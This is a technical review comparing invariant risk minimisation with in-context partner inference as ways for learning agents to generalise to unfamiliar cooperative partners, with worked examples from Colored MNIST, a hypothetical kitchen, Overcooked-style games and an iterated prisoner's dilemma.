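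In the two-input example, the slope for the pooled rule is +0.59 when s = 10 and −0.59 when s = 20. Smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first environment, and larger ones would reduce it in the second. The slopes cancel when added, so pooled training stops there. IRMv1 squares them before adding, which gives a penalty of 0.69. Among linear rules, only the X1 rule and the rule that always predicts zero have no penalty in either environment, and the X1 rule has the lower error.

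The total training error is 1.9 for the pooled rule and 30 for the X1 rule, so IRMv1 ranks the X1 rule above the pooled rule only when λ exceeds about 41. The sample code in the 2019 paper multiplies the error by 0.00001 and the penalty by 1, which is equivalent to a λ of 100,000.

IRMv1 also only approximates the original problem. Its penalty tests only whether rescaling the predictions would improve them, so a predictor can pass even if a more complicated final rule would improve it in one environment. The objective can have several local minima, and the one training reaches may depend on where it starts.

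### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. A program that recognises every digit can therefore predict only 75% of the labels correctly.

They then coloured each image red or green to match its label, except for 20% of images in one training environment and 10% in the other. A program that looks only at colour is therefore right 85% of the time in training, better than any program that looks only at shape. In the test environment, the colour disagreed with the label in 90% of images, so the same program is right only 10% of the time.

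| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

The figures for the three trained methods are averages over ten runs. Compared with empirical risk minimisation, IRMv1 was about 17 points less accurate in training and about 50 points more accurate in the test. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a network trained on images without colour, although colour was never specified as the problem.

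The experiment shows that the method can work on images when the data have the structure it assumes. The result is weak evidence about ordinary data, because the designers made the spurious feature the stronger predictor in training and then reversed the correlation. Lopez-Paz, a co-inventor of IRM, now calls the evidence that it improves on pooled training "limited".

### Mixtures and what lies beyond them

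Training for the worst environment is an older way to prepare for change. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines it as minimising the largest expected loss over all mixtures of the training groups. As with mixes of partners, the worst mixture is always a single group.

In Colored MNIST, this objective favours colour, because a colour rule is wrong 20% of the time in the harder training environment, while a perfect shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in both. The objective protects against any mixture of the two environments, but colour disagrees with the label in 10% to 20% of images in every such mixture, and in 90% of images in the test environment. Reaching 90% would take a weight of 8 on the harder environment and −7 on the easier one (8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%), and a mixture can't have negative weights.

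Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, tried worst-environment training on their own copy of Colored MNIST. It reached 84.3% accuracy in training and 15.2% in the test, while pooled training reached 10.5% in the test. In the two-input example, worst-environment training is slightly worse than pooled training at ignoring X2. Every linear rule has a larger error at s = 20 than at s = 10, except the rule that copies X2, whose error is 1 in both. Worst-environment training therefore chooses the best rule for s = 20, which has an error of 0.95 there and puts a weight of 0.95 on X2.

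*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) instead proposes allowing negative weights up to a limit. In the extreme case, the method requires the error to be equal in all training environments. This requirement also rules out using colour in Colored MNIST, since a colour rule has different errors in the two training environments.

Worst-environment training can remove a spurious feature if the feature fails outright somewhere in the training data. Sagawa and colleagues built a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land, but the method treated them as a separate group, which a rule based on the background gets wrong. With strong regularisation (a penalty that stops the network from memorising its training images), accuracy on the worst group was 21.3% under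 pooled training and 84.6% under worst-environment training. IRM does not need such a group. The spurious link can be strong in every environment, as long as its strength varies between them.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* points out that IRM shouldn't be expected to beat pooled training if only the mix of inputs changes between environments. The right answer to each input is then the same everywhere, so the full input already gives an invariant predictor, and there is no spurious feature to discard.

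### The linear guarantee

Extrapolating from a few environments to all of them needs a theorem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove one for linear predictors under the following assumptions:

Y = γ·Z1 + ε

X = S(Z1, Z2)

The hidden variables Z1 are linked to the answer by weights γ, which are the same in every environment. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. Z2 stands for everything else and may be correlated with both Z1 and ε in ways that change between environments. The predictor receives only X, which a linear map S produces by mixing Z1 and Z2. Z1 must be recoverable from X by a linear operation.

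The number of environments has to exceed d − r + d/r. Here d is the number of input variables, and r is the rank of Φ, which is the number of independent combinations of inputs that Φ keeps. With ten inputs, a Φ of rank 1 needs more than 19 environments and a Φ of rank 5 needs more than 7. The environments must also be varied enough to be in what the paper calls linear general position. Each environment e defines a vector

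E_e[X Xᵀ] x − E_e[X ε]

for any non-zero vector x, where E_e is the average in that environment. Whichever x one picks, the vectors from all the training environments together must span more than d − r dimensions. An environment that nearly duplicates the others adds little to the span.

If these conditions hold, any predictor that has a representation of rank r and is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. The proof is by contradiction. If such a predictor differed from the true rule, invariance in training would force Φ to send all the vectors above to zero. But a Φ of rank r can send only d − r dimensions to zero, and the vectors span more than that.

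Almost all possible environments satisfy the variety condition (the exceptions have measure zero, so a random draw would almost never produce one). The required number of environments is harder to satisfy because it grows with the number of inputs. It can also be more than necessary. In the two-input example, the theorem requires more than three environments, although two are enough. The guarantee also applies only to exact averages, and a real data set gives only estimates of them.

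Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, connects invariance to accuracy:

test error ≤ δ_ERR + C · δ_INV

δ_ERR is a limit on the training error at every value of the features, C is the largest possible loss, and δ_INV is the most that the distribution of answers for given features can differ between any two environments. If the training error is at most 0.10, the largest loss is 1 and the answers differ by at most 0.05, the error in a new environment is at most 0.15. But δ_INV covers the unseen environments too, so nobody can measure it from training data. The linear theorem matters because it gives conditions under which invariance in training is enough.

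Less has been proven for neural networks. The thesis includes a nonlinear version of the theorem, but it assumes a variety condition that Arjovsky could not show holds in general, and he calls the result mostly illustrative. He does prove that two environments are almost always enough for a family of problems that includes Colored MNIST. In these problems, the answer has two possible values, and the input combines the answer's hidden cause with a two-valued effect of the answer. The proof requires full invariance, which is stricter than the condition IRMv1 enforces.

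### IRM Games

Ahuja and colleagues turn the search for an invariant predictor into a game. Each environment gets its own final rule, and the prediction is the average of these rules. The algorithm goes through the environments in turn, adjusting each one's rule so that the average predicts that environment's data better. It has reached a Nash equilibrium when changing any one environment's rule alone would not reduce the error on that environment's data.

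It can be proved that the averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that adding or rescaling allowed rules always gives another allowed rule. With two environments, either one can make the average equal any allowed rule by choosing twice that rule minus the other environment's rule. An equilibrium is therefore possible only if the average is optimal for both.

In the two-input example, the best weight on the spurious feature X2 is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. If both environments' weights start at 0.93, training in the first moves its weight to 0.89 to bring the average to 0.91. Training in the second then moves its weight to 1.01 to bring the average to 0.95, the first weight moves to 0.81, and so on without end. Ahuja and colleagues saw a similar oscillation on coloured images of clothing, where accuracy swung between about 88% and 75%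 as the predictor used colour and then stopped using it. They ended training in a low-accuracy phase, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy plot.

On Colored MNIST, the better of the paper's two versions averaged 59.9% test accuracy, against 62.8% for the paper's own run of IRM. That version's results varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 9.6 for IRM. On the coloured clothing images, the better of the two versions scored 70.2% and IRM scored 55.3%.

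In IRM Games, the "players" are data sources rather than partners, and a "best response" is an adjustment to the predictor during training. The finished predictor doesn't interact with anyone, so these results are not evidence about cooperation with strangers. The original IRM paper comes closer to the subject in its closing dialogue, where one of two imaginary students suggests treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments.

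## The case for learning what stays the same across partners

To apply IRM to partners, a designer treats each training partner as an environment and keeps separate records of play with each one. The agent then looks for features of the game that require the same response with every partner. Supporters hope that such an agent can cope with a stranger unlike any mixture of its training partners.

### From photographs to partners

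| Part of IRM | Cows and camels | Play with partners |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Photographs from one country | Games with one frozen partner |
| Input X | A photograph | What the agent observes and remembers |
| Answer Y | The animal | The right action, or the return each action leads to |
| Features Φ(X) | The animal's shape | Cues such as which jobs remain to be done |
| Final rule w | Turns features into a label | Turns features into an action |
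| Risk R_e | Average error in that country | Minus the expected return with that partner |
| Spurious feature | The background | A cue whose link to the right action changes with the partner |

The answer Y is the hardest part to carry over. A labelled photograph comes with the correct answer, but a game supplies only rewards, often many steps after the action that earned them. One solution is to drop the labels and use the return directly. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, rewrote IRM's constraint in this way for agents that must act in several "domains", their word for environments. With partners as the domains, and π∘Φ for a policy that sees only the features Φ, their problem becomes:

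maximise over Φ and π: Σ_k J(π∘Φ, π_k)

subject to: for every training partner k, no other policy π′ makes J(π′∘Φ, π_k) higher

In words, once the agent has reduced its observations to Φ, one policy must be the best response to every training partner.

Another solution is to have the agent predict the return from each action, and to require one prediction rule to be the best with every partner. This condition is stricter, because the same action can be best with two partners but lead to a higher return with one than with the other.

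### A hypothetical kitchen

Suppose an agent must repeatedly choose between fetching an onion and fetching a dish, and each is the right choice half the time. It has two cues. The first is which subtask is still open, which indicates the right action 75% of the time with every partner. The second is where the partner stands. The two training partners usually stand beside the job they are doing, so choosing the other job is right 90% of the time with the first partner and 80% with the second. A stranger usually waits beside the job it wants the agent to do, so the same rule is right only 10% of the time. The agent meets the training partners equally often, and the two cues are independent given the right action.

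| Rule | First training partner | Second training partner | Training average | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the open subtask | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the partner's position | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Do the opposite of what position suggests | 10% | 20% | 15% | 90% |

The cues disagree in 32.5% of training decisions, and position is then right about 65% of the time. An agent trained on the pooled data therefore always follows position, and scores 85% in training but 10% with the stranger. An agent that looks for invariance detects that position is right 90% of the time with one partner and 80% with the other, so no single level of confidence in position is best for both. Using both cues doesn't help, because when they agree they are right 96% of the time with the first partner and 92% with the second. The open subtask is right 75% of the time with both partners, and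 an agent that relies on it alone scores 75% both in training and with the stranger.

Whether this is a good trade depends on who the strangers are. The invariant rule has the higher average score if more than about 13% of strangers reverse the position cue and the rest resemble the training partners. But it is not the best rule for any partner in the table. With a stranger who reverses the cue, an agent that recognised this habit could do the opposite of what position suggests and score 90%.

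The example also shows why it matters whether the agent's answer is an action or a prediction. If the agent is judged only by its actions, as in the constraint on returns, and Φ keeps only position, then "follow position" is the best policy with both training partners. It therefore satisfies the constraint, and it earns more than following the open subtask. The constraint rules out position only if the cue is right less than half the time with one of the training partners. But then the cue's training average is below 75% even if it is always right with the other partner, so pooled training would drop it too. In this kitchen, a constraint on actions alone adds nothing to pooled training. The difference between 90% and 80% counts against the position cue only if the agent has to predict returns or probabilities.

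### Do partners create spurious cues?

Game-playing agents do pick up cues of this kind. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports that agents playing the video game Pong learn to locate the ball from the vertical position of the opponent's paddle. This shortcut works while the opponent tracks the ball, but an agent that depends on it struggles against an opponent that stops moving after each return. The ball's own position would be a reliable cue against both opponents.

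But many failures with strangers have other causes. Gessler and colleagues traced most of the cross-play gap in Overcooked to unfamiliar states. If the best action in each state is the same with every partner, the agent needs more experience, and penalising unstable cues won't help. If partners have clashing conventions, there may be no invariant policy to find. IRM has an advantage only when a stable cue exists but the agent relies on a stronger, unstable one instead. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens in games such as Overcooked or Hanabi.

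### The nearest experiments

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains an agent with an IRM penalty, using partners as the environments, and then tests it with held-out partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) lists the main approaches to partner generalisation as diverse populations, partner modelling, varied game settings and methods that seek both quality and diversity. None of these is an invariance penalty. The evidence for learning what stays the same across partners is therefore indirect. It comes from agents that act alone, programs that learn from demonstrations and programs that forecast how people will move.

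Sonar and colleagues had robots in mind, including some that work near people and must handle new patterns of human motion, but their experiments did not include a second agent. Their algorithm adapts IRM Games by giving each domain its own policy instead of its own final rule.

In one test of Invariant Policy Optimization, a simulated robot has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained in 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green, and was then tested with grey keys. The software stores colours as numbers, and grey is the furthest from red and green. Invariant Policy Optimization and ordinary training on the pooled layouts both gave an average reward of 0.94 in training. With grey keys, ordinary training averaged 0.80 and Invariant Policy Optimization averaged 0.85, with standard deviations over ten runs of 0.12 and 0.03 respectively. The difference of 0.05 is only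 about 1.3 standard errors, and the more noticeable change is that the results varied less. The test also matches IRM only loosely. Key colour had no link to the right action in training, so it was irrelevant rather than spurious, and a policy that depended on colour could still be optimal in both training domains.

A control problem in the same paper is closer to the kitchen example. The agent receives 20 numbers that fully describe the system's state and 1,000 "distractor" numbers that also depend on the state, but differently in each domain. An agent that relies on the distractors will therefore perform poorly in a new domain. The table gives the average cost in new domains. Lower is better, and an agent that sees the state directly would have a cost of 32.1.

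| Training domains | Pooled training | Invariant Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 78.8 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 43.2 |

These differences are large compared with the variation between runs. In a third test, robots learned to open doors with almost no friction in the hinge and then faced doors with much stiffer hinges. At the highest friction, robots trained for invariance opened 81.0% of the doors and those trained on pooled data opened 78.2%, with standard deviations of about 13 points over five runs. All five robots trained for invariance pulled the handle with the inside of their hook, while three of the five trained on pooled data pushed with the outside, which works less reliably on stiff doors.

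The closest work to treating partners as environments uses expert demonstrators in place of partners. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an expert is pursuing from a record of the expert's behaviour. They assume that the experts share a goal but have personal preferences about how to reach it. They treat each expert as an environment and add the IRMv1 penalty so that the inferred reward reflects the shared goal and not the preferences.

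In a small grid, three groups of experts travelled between the same two corners by different routes, and one route was far more common than the others. The reward inferred from pooled data partly traced the routes and gave no useful guidance elsewhere. With the penalty, the inferred reward reflected all the routes. A partner-invariant agent would need roughly this, since cooks who walk round a kitchen in different directions may still agree on what has to be done.

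In larger experiments, Ovinnikov and colleagues used simulated walking robots. They inferred a reward from ten demonstrations, changed the robot's physical properties, such as its body mass, and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. With one of three base methods, a two-legged walker with altered mass scored −3 without a penalty, 3,388 with a standard smoothness penalty on the reward function, and 4,163 with the invariance penalty. A one-legged hopper scored 78, 3,383 and 3,335, so the smoothness penalty was enough there. The invariance penalty beat the smoothness penalty in most other comparisons, although the researchers chose the penalty strengths separately for each task. The demonstrators also varied little, because they were trained policies with random noise added to their actions. The experiments tested transfer to changed physics rather than to unfamiliar experts, and none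 involved cooperation.

### When pooling partners reverses the answer

A result from ad hoc teamwork supports IRM's objection to pooling data, although the remedy differs from IRM's. Many agents sort their partners into types and learn one response to each type. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the response that looks best for a type can be the worst for every partner of that type.

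Xing and colleagues open with the example of a pet-boarding shop whose owner has two ways of looking after cats. The first satisfies 600 of 1,000 customers and the second 500 of 1,000, so the first seems better for cats in general. Yet the second is better for both kittens and adult cats. This is Simpson's paradox, and it can occur when the two methods are tried on different mixtures of kittens and adults. They also use a medical study with real figures for two kidney stone treatments as a test case.

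| | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones, recovered | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones, recovered | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients, recovered | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery has the higher recovery rate for both sizes of stone but the lower rate overall, because surgeons used it mainly on large stones, which are harder to treat. In the terms of ad hoc teamwork, the treatment is the agent's policy π, "kidney stones" is the type and the size of the stone is the individual partner n. The two ways of averaging are:

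correct average: Σ_n p(success | π, n) · p(n)

pooled average: Σ_n p(success | π, n) · p(n | π)

The pooled average for each policy reflects the mix of partners that policy happened to meet. CTCAT, the method Xing and colleagues propose, corrects for this by weighting each result by p(π)/p(π | n), which gives more weight to results from policies the agent seldom tried with that partner. For open surgery, the weight is about 2.05 for small stones and 0.65 for large ones. The corrected recovery rates are 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed surgery, the reverse of the pooled figures. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, estimated 77% and 83% for open and closed surgery, while CTCAT estimated 84% and 79%.

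Xing and colleagues also tested the method in a game where two predators must catch the same prey. The agent chose among four policies, one of which was designed to be the best with every partner. By changing how often each partner appeared, they could make four established methods for ad hoc teamwork prefer any of the other three policies, while CTCAT's choices stayed consistent. Letting the agents watch their partner for up to 15 steps raised the share of correct choices by about 10% for most of the other methods, but it didn't remove the bias from how the training data arose, and they remained about 40% behind CTCAT.

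The paradox can arise only if the agent's policy is linked to the partners it meets. Fictitious Co-Play draws each partner at random regardless of the agent's policy, so p(n | π) equals p(n) and the draw causes no confounding. Xing and colleagues mention that curiosity-driven exploration and stored data from earlier play can create this link. Their correction requires the agent to know which partner produced each result and assumes that nothing else distorts the comparison.

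Like IRM, CTCAT uses the identity of the data source, but it does so to estimate the average that pooled training was meant to maximise, not to look for stable cues. In the hypothetical kitchen, the agent already meets both training partners equally often, so the correction would change nothing and the agent would still follow position.

### The agent's policy shapes its data

IRM assumes that each environment has a fixed data distribution. Changing how an image classifier identifies cows does not affect which photographs it receives next. But an agent that changes its policy reaches different states, so its data depend on both the partner and the agent.

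An agent's own policy can create spurious features. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and demonstrates it in a maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. A trained agent takes the upper route after green and the lower route after purple. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. When a patch of ice pushes it from one route to the other, it goes to the wrong goal.

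In the experiments, PPO, an algorithm that learns only from play by its current policy, developed this habit. DQN, which also learns from stored play by earlier versions of itself, did not develop it when it stored 100,000 steps. When it stored only 10,000, its performance on ice also declined. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the habit in this maze but not in another.

Comparing partners may not expose such a habit. A cook that always walks round the left side of the kitchen after serving a soup might come to treat being on the left as a sign that the pot is empty. Because this sign comes from the cook's own route, it is equally reliable with every training partner, and an invariance penalty would not discourage the cook from using it. The sign will become unreliable with a stranger who blocks the left side. Suau and colleagues suggest remedies that all widen the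 range of situations the agent experiences, which is closer to the coverage view than to IRM.

In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) argue that plain IRM does not suit sequences of decisions because it ignores the effect of each action on later states. They added the IRMv1 penalty to four methods that learn to imitate an expert from recorded data. In four simulated control tasks, the penalty generally did not improve performance and made training less stable.

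They also used hospital records to predict when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator, adding a variable that matched the doctor's decision 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments and 80% of the time in the test. Although this setup resembles Colored MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy for only one of the four methods, from 78.3% to 79.1%, and lowered it for the other three, in one case from 79.4% to 76.6%. The neglect of later states can't fully explain these results, because the test only compared each predicted decision with the recorded one.

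Bica and colleagues' method reached 85.5%. It is also designed to learn invariant features, but by training them until a second network can't predict which environment they came from, and it learns a model of how the state changes. The weak results are therefore stronger evidence against adding IRMv1 to an existing method than against invariance as a goal.

### Partners react

Even a frozen partner responds to what the agent does, because its policy takes the current state as input. In the hypothetical kitchen, position might be right 90% of the time with the first partner, but only while the agent follows position. If the agent starts to follow the open subtask, it moves differently, the partner ends up standing elsewhere, and that figure may change, as may even the 75% for the open subtask. An agent therefore can't establish which cues are stable from a record of past play alone, and has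 to check again as its policy changes.

The answer Y can also change. An action's value depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so the correct prediction shifts during training even if the partner's policy stays the same. IRM's linear theorem assumes a fixed relationship between the stable features and the answer, and it covers neither kind of change.

### The best action may depend on the partner

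Sonar and colleagues require their training domains to differ only in ways that leave the optimal action unchanged. Differences in key colour meet this condition, but differences in partners' conventions do not. If one partner in the single-round meeting-point game always goes to A and another always goes to B, no policy is optimal with both, so the constraint has no solution.

In less extreme cases, an invariance penalty may discard information that the agent needs. Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021) found this in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, where they used an IRM-style penalty to predict how people walk among others. Their programs forecast 4.8 seconds of movement from everyone's movements over the previous 3.2 seconds. The paper divides the influences on movement into physical laws, which are the same everywhere; spurious features, such as sensor noise; and styles,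 such as how much distance people keep from one another. Styles vary from place to place, as spurious features do, but they affect where people go.

The penalty worked well against a spurious feature in a test by Liu and colleagues, who treated five locations in recordings of pedestrians as separate environments. They added a false "noise level" that rose with the curvature of a person's path, and varied the strength of this link from one to eight times a base level across the four training locations. When the link was 64 times the base level at the fifth location, the average error under pooled training was 3.0, about three times its level within the training range. With the penalty, the forecasts changed much less. On the original recordings, the penalty also reduced the average error at a held-out location from 0.536 to 0.457.

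The penalty did not help with a change of style. In this experiment, simulated people crossed a circle while keeping a minimum distance of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres in training and 0.6 metres in testing.

| Method | Error, training styles | Error, new style |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.113 | 0.192 |
| Invariance penalty | 0.115 | 0.191 |
| Separate style component | 0.063 | 0.112 |
| Penalty and style component | 0.065 | 0.107 |

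Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty tends to drop style because style changes between environments. The separate component receives a longer sample of movement in the current style and adjusts the forecast to fit. This component accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the penalty adds a little. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that most motion forecasting methods still lose a great deal of accuracy outside the kind of data they were trained on.

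Conventions differ from one partner to the next, but an agent often has to know its partner's convention to choose well. The rule that stays the same across partners may therefore be a rule for using what the partner has just done, such as "go where your partner went last time". An agent can follow such a rule only if it pays attention to the partner during play.

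## The case for working out who the partner is during play

Supporters of the adaptation view point out that different partners often require different responses. When they do, training cannot produce one course of action that suits everyone. The agent has to learn about its partner during play, and training can only make it better at that.

### The meeting-point game with a visible first step

When one training partner always goes to A and another always goes to B, no fixed choice is best with both. But if the agent can see its partner's first step before it chooses, the rule "go where the partner is heading" scores 1 with both partners, and no policy can do better with either. IRM's constraint then has a solution, in which Φ keeps the direction of the partner's first step and one final rule is optimal with everyone. The map from observed behaviour to response is invariant, although the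 action still changes with the partner.

On this account, something must still hold across partners, as the invariance view says, since otherwise practice with some would not help with others. But the agent should not aim for behaviour that ignores who its partner is. An invariance penalty would also add little here. The right response to each first step is the same with both partners, and only the frequency of the two directions differs, so pooled training finds the rule without the penalty.

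The constraint fails again if the evidence is imperfect. Suppose each partner's first step points towards its destination only 90% of the time. Following that step scores 0.9 with both partners, but "always go to A" scores 1 with the partner who goes to A, and the same holds for B, so following the step is no longer a best response to either. The constraint compares the agent with one that already knows its partner, and an agent that has to find out will usually do a little worse. Observing more steps narrows the gap. If the steps are independent, following the majority of three is right 97% of the time, and following the majority of five 99%.

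### Memory trained across partners

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to adapt. The agent's neural network has an internal state that serves as memory and changes at every step of an episode, while its weights change only during training. The agent meets a new partner in each training episode, so the weights come to encode a procedure for learning about partners. The objective is still average return, as in pooled training, but the policy takes the history of the episode as input.

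Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2021), in *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in two games of 50 steps. In one, both players pull one of five levers at each step and score 1 if they match. Neither can reuse a lever until it has pulled all five. Each partner repeats a fixed order, so there are 120 possible partners. In the other game, a speaker sees which of five landmarks holds a reward and sends a signal, and a listener picks a landmark. Each partner has its own code, which again gives 120 partners. They trained the agent with 60 partners and tested it with the other 60.

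The best network received its own previous action and the previous reward as inputs. With the held-out partners it averaged 35.0 points in the lever game and 34.9 in the signalling game, where random play would earn 10 and an agent that knew its partner in advance would earn 50. Networks with a memory but no reward input scored below random play. In the lever game the agent never sees which lever its partner pulled, so the reward is its only evidence. The reward input might matter less in a game like Overcooked, where the agent can watch its partner.

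Charakorn and colleagues also compared these agents with pairs that had simply learned together.

| Pairing | Lever game | Signalling game |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that learned together | 48.8 | 38.8 |
| Such agents with partners from other runs | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| Meta-trained agents from different runs | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Meta-trained agent with an agent from the first row | 32.6 | 25.6 |

The last row is the most encouraging, because the meta-trained agents had practised only with fixed programs, whereas the partners in that row had learned their behaviour. The agents also coped with episodes ten times as long as those in training, and with a change of partner partway through. In the signalling game, however, they adapted more slowly to later partners than to the first. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the network uses its blank starting state to recognise a new partner, and nothing resets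 that state when the partner changes.

Agents with memory still needed training partners that covered the range of behaviour. They adapted better when they trained with more partners. When all 60 partners came from one part of the range, the agents did as well as before in training but much worse with held-out partners.

### Placing a new partner among familiar ones

A network trained only on reward may or may not form a useful summary of its partner. Jiang, Yu and Lu (2021), in *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling*, train the summary separately. An encoder φ turns the history h of an episode into a list of numbers, or code, and the policy receives this code as an extra input. For two training partners i and j, the encoder minimises

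(‖φ(h_i) − φ(h_j)‖ − d(π_i, π_j))²

Here ‖·‖ is the distance between the codes and d is the distance between the partners' policies. Partners who behave alike should therefore get similar codes, and a stranger's code should be close to those of the training partners who behave like the stranger.

When the set of possible actions is fixed, Jiang and colleagues estimate d by holding the agent's policy constant and counting how often each combination of its action and the partner's action occurs. They compare the counts for two partners using a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. Suppose three partners in the meeting-point game go to A 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.88 between the middle partner and each of the others, and 3.52 between the outer two. No set of codes can match these numbers exactly,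 because two codes that are each 0.88 from a third can be at most 1.76 apart, but the codes can preserve the order.

Most of the tests used opponents. In one, the agent tries to touch a target guarded by a defender, which leaves the target to confront the agent once the agent comes within a certain distance. Training used distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.75 and 1.0, and the test used 0.5, which makes it a mild test because 0.5 lies inside the training range. The agent with these codes earned more reward than agents with three alternative designs, and the unseen defender's code reflected its place among the training defenders. The codes also helped in a second task, where an opponent pulled a ball away from the centre, sometimes with more force than any training opponent had used.

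In the third task, a goalkeeper faced seven unfamiliar football shooters. The training set contained three different shooters, one of them entered twice under separate labels. An encoder trained to separate partners with different labels did badly because it tried to separate two identical shooters. An encoder trained to predict the opponent's next action also did worse, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the shooters' randomness. Their own measure ignores the order of actions, so it cannot distinguish a partner who alternates between A and B from one who plays A for the first half of the game and B for the second.

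### Predicting a partner who is out of sight

The agent often can't watch its partner all the time. Yang and colleagues propose Predicting Intention of Partner (PIP), which gives the agent a separate memory for estimating what an unseen partner is doing. One part estimates where the partner is now and where it will be up to 20 steps later. Another predicts the partner's actions over the next nine steps and its general tendencies after that. The simulator supplies the partner's true positions and actions as training targets, but during play the agent has only its own observations.

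PIP's training partners come from a generative model of recorded games. Partners who behave differently can look the same when part of their movement is hidden, so Yang and colleagues first train a model on everything either player can see, then train a second model to make the same distinctions from only one player's view.

They tested PIP with 12 held-out partners in a cooking game where each cook sees only a seven-by-seven window. It scored 249.0 in the most open kitchen, where the next best method scored 165.5, and 125.8 in a ring-shaped kitchen, where the next best scored 77.3. In a kitchen that forces the cooks to work in separate areas, it was ahead by only 25.4 to 24.0, well within the margin of error. Removing parts of the method in the open kitchen gave these scores:

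| | Ordinary generated partners | Improved generated partners |
|---|---|---|
| No partner predictions | 163.3 | 181.6 |
| With partner predictions | 183.1 | 249.0 |

The predictions added about 20 points with the ordinary partners and 67 with the improved ones. Inference and coverage therefore seem to complement each other here, since an agent has more to gain from recognising partners when its training partners really differ.

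It also matters how the agent makes its predictions. When Yang and colleagues added similar prediction tasks to the main network of an older method, without giving them their own memory, the score fell from 163.3 to 88.7. When they blocked PIP's predictions from reaching the policy, PIP's performance fell most with the partners who were out of sight most often. In a separate test, 66 people each played with PIP and two other agents. They scored highest with PIP and ranked it first most often. The main practical obstacle is getting the training data. A simulator can easily record a partner's true position and later actions, but these may be hard to obtain elsewhere.

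### Inference and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In February 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google reported in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that training with varied partners can lead agents to infer whom they face without a separate mechanism for it, and that this can make selfish agents cooperate. They used a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Both players earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player earns −1. Each agent maximises only its own reward, and agents that learn this game independently usually end up defecting.

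The learning agents played half of their training games with another learning agent and half with fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of co-player they had, so they had to infer it from the moves.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. One was A2C, a standard method that treats other agents as part of the game. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward from the history h of the game. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds and estimate the return Q(h,a) that would follow each action a. It then chooses with probabilities

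π(a|h) ∝ p(a|h) · exp(β Q(h,a))

where p(a|h) is the network's prediction of the agent's own action and β, set at 0.01, controls how strongly the estimates shift it. The agent plays 20,000 games in this way, retrains the network on all games so far, and repeats the cycle for 30 phases.

Agents of both types learned to cooperate with each other in the mixed pool, on average over ten runs. To find out why, Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages:

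1. They trained a PPI agent only with the fixed strategies. It learned to identify its co-player during a game and switch to the best response. This is in-context learning, since the agent's behaviour changes with the history while its weights stay the same.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping the larger share. If a co-player always cooperates and the extorter defects in a quarter of the rounds, for example, the extorter averages 1.25 and the co-player 0.5. The co-player still does better than the 0 it would get from mutual defection.
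3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each one's pressure moved the other towards cooperation within a game, and changes to their weights then reinforced the shift.

In the mixed pool these stages overlap. The fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, which makes them open to extortion, and mutual extortion pushes both towards cooperation. Partway through training, Weis and colleagues saw agents of both types try to extort each other early in a game and cooperate more later.

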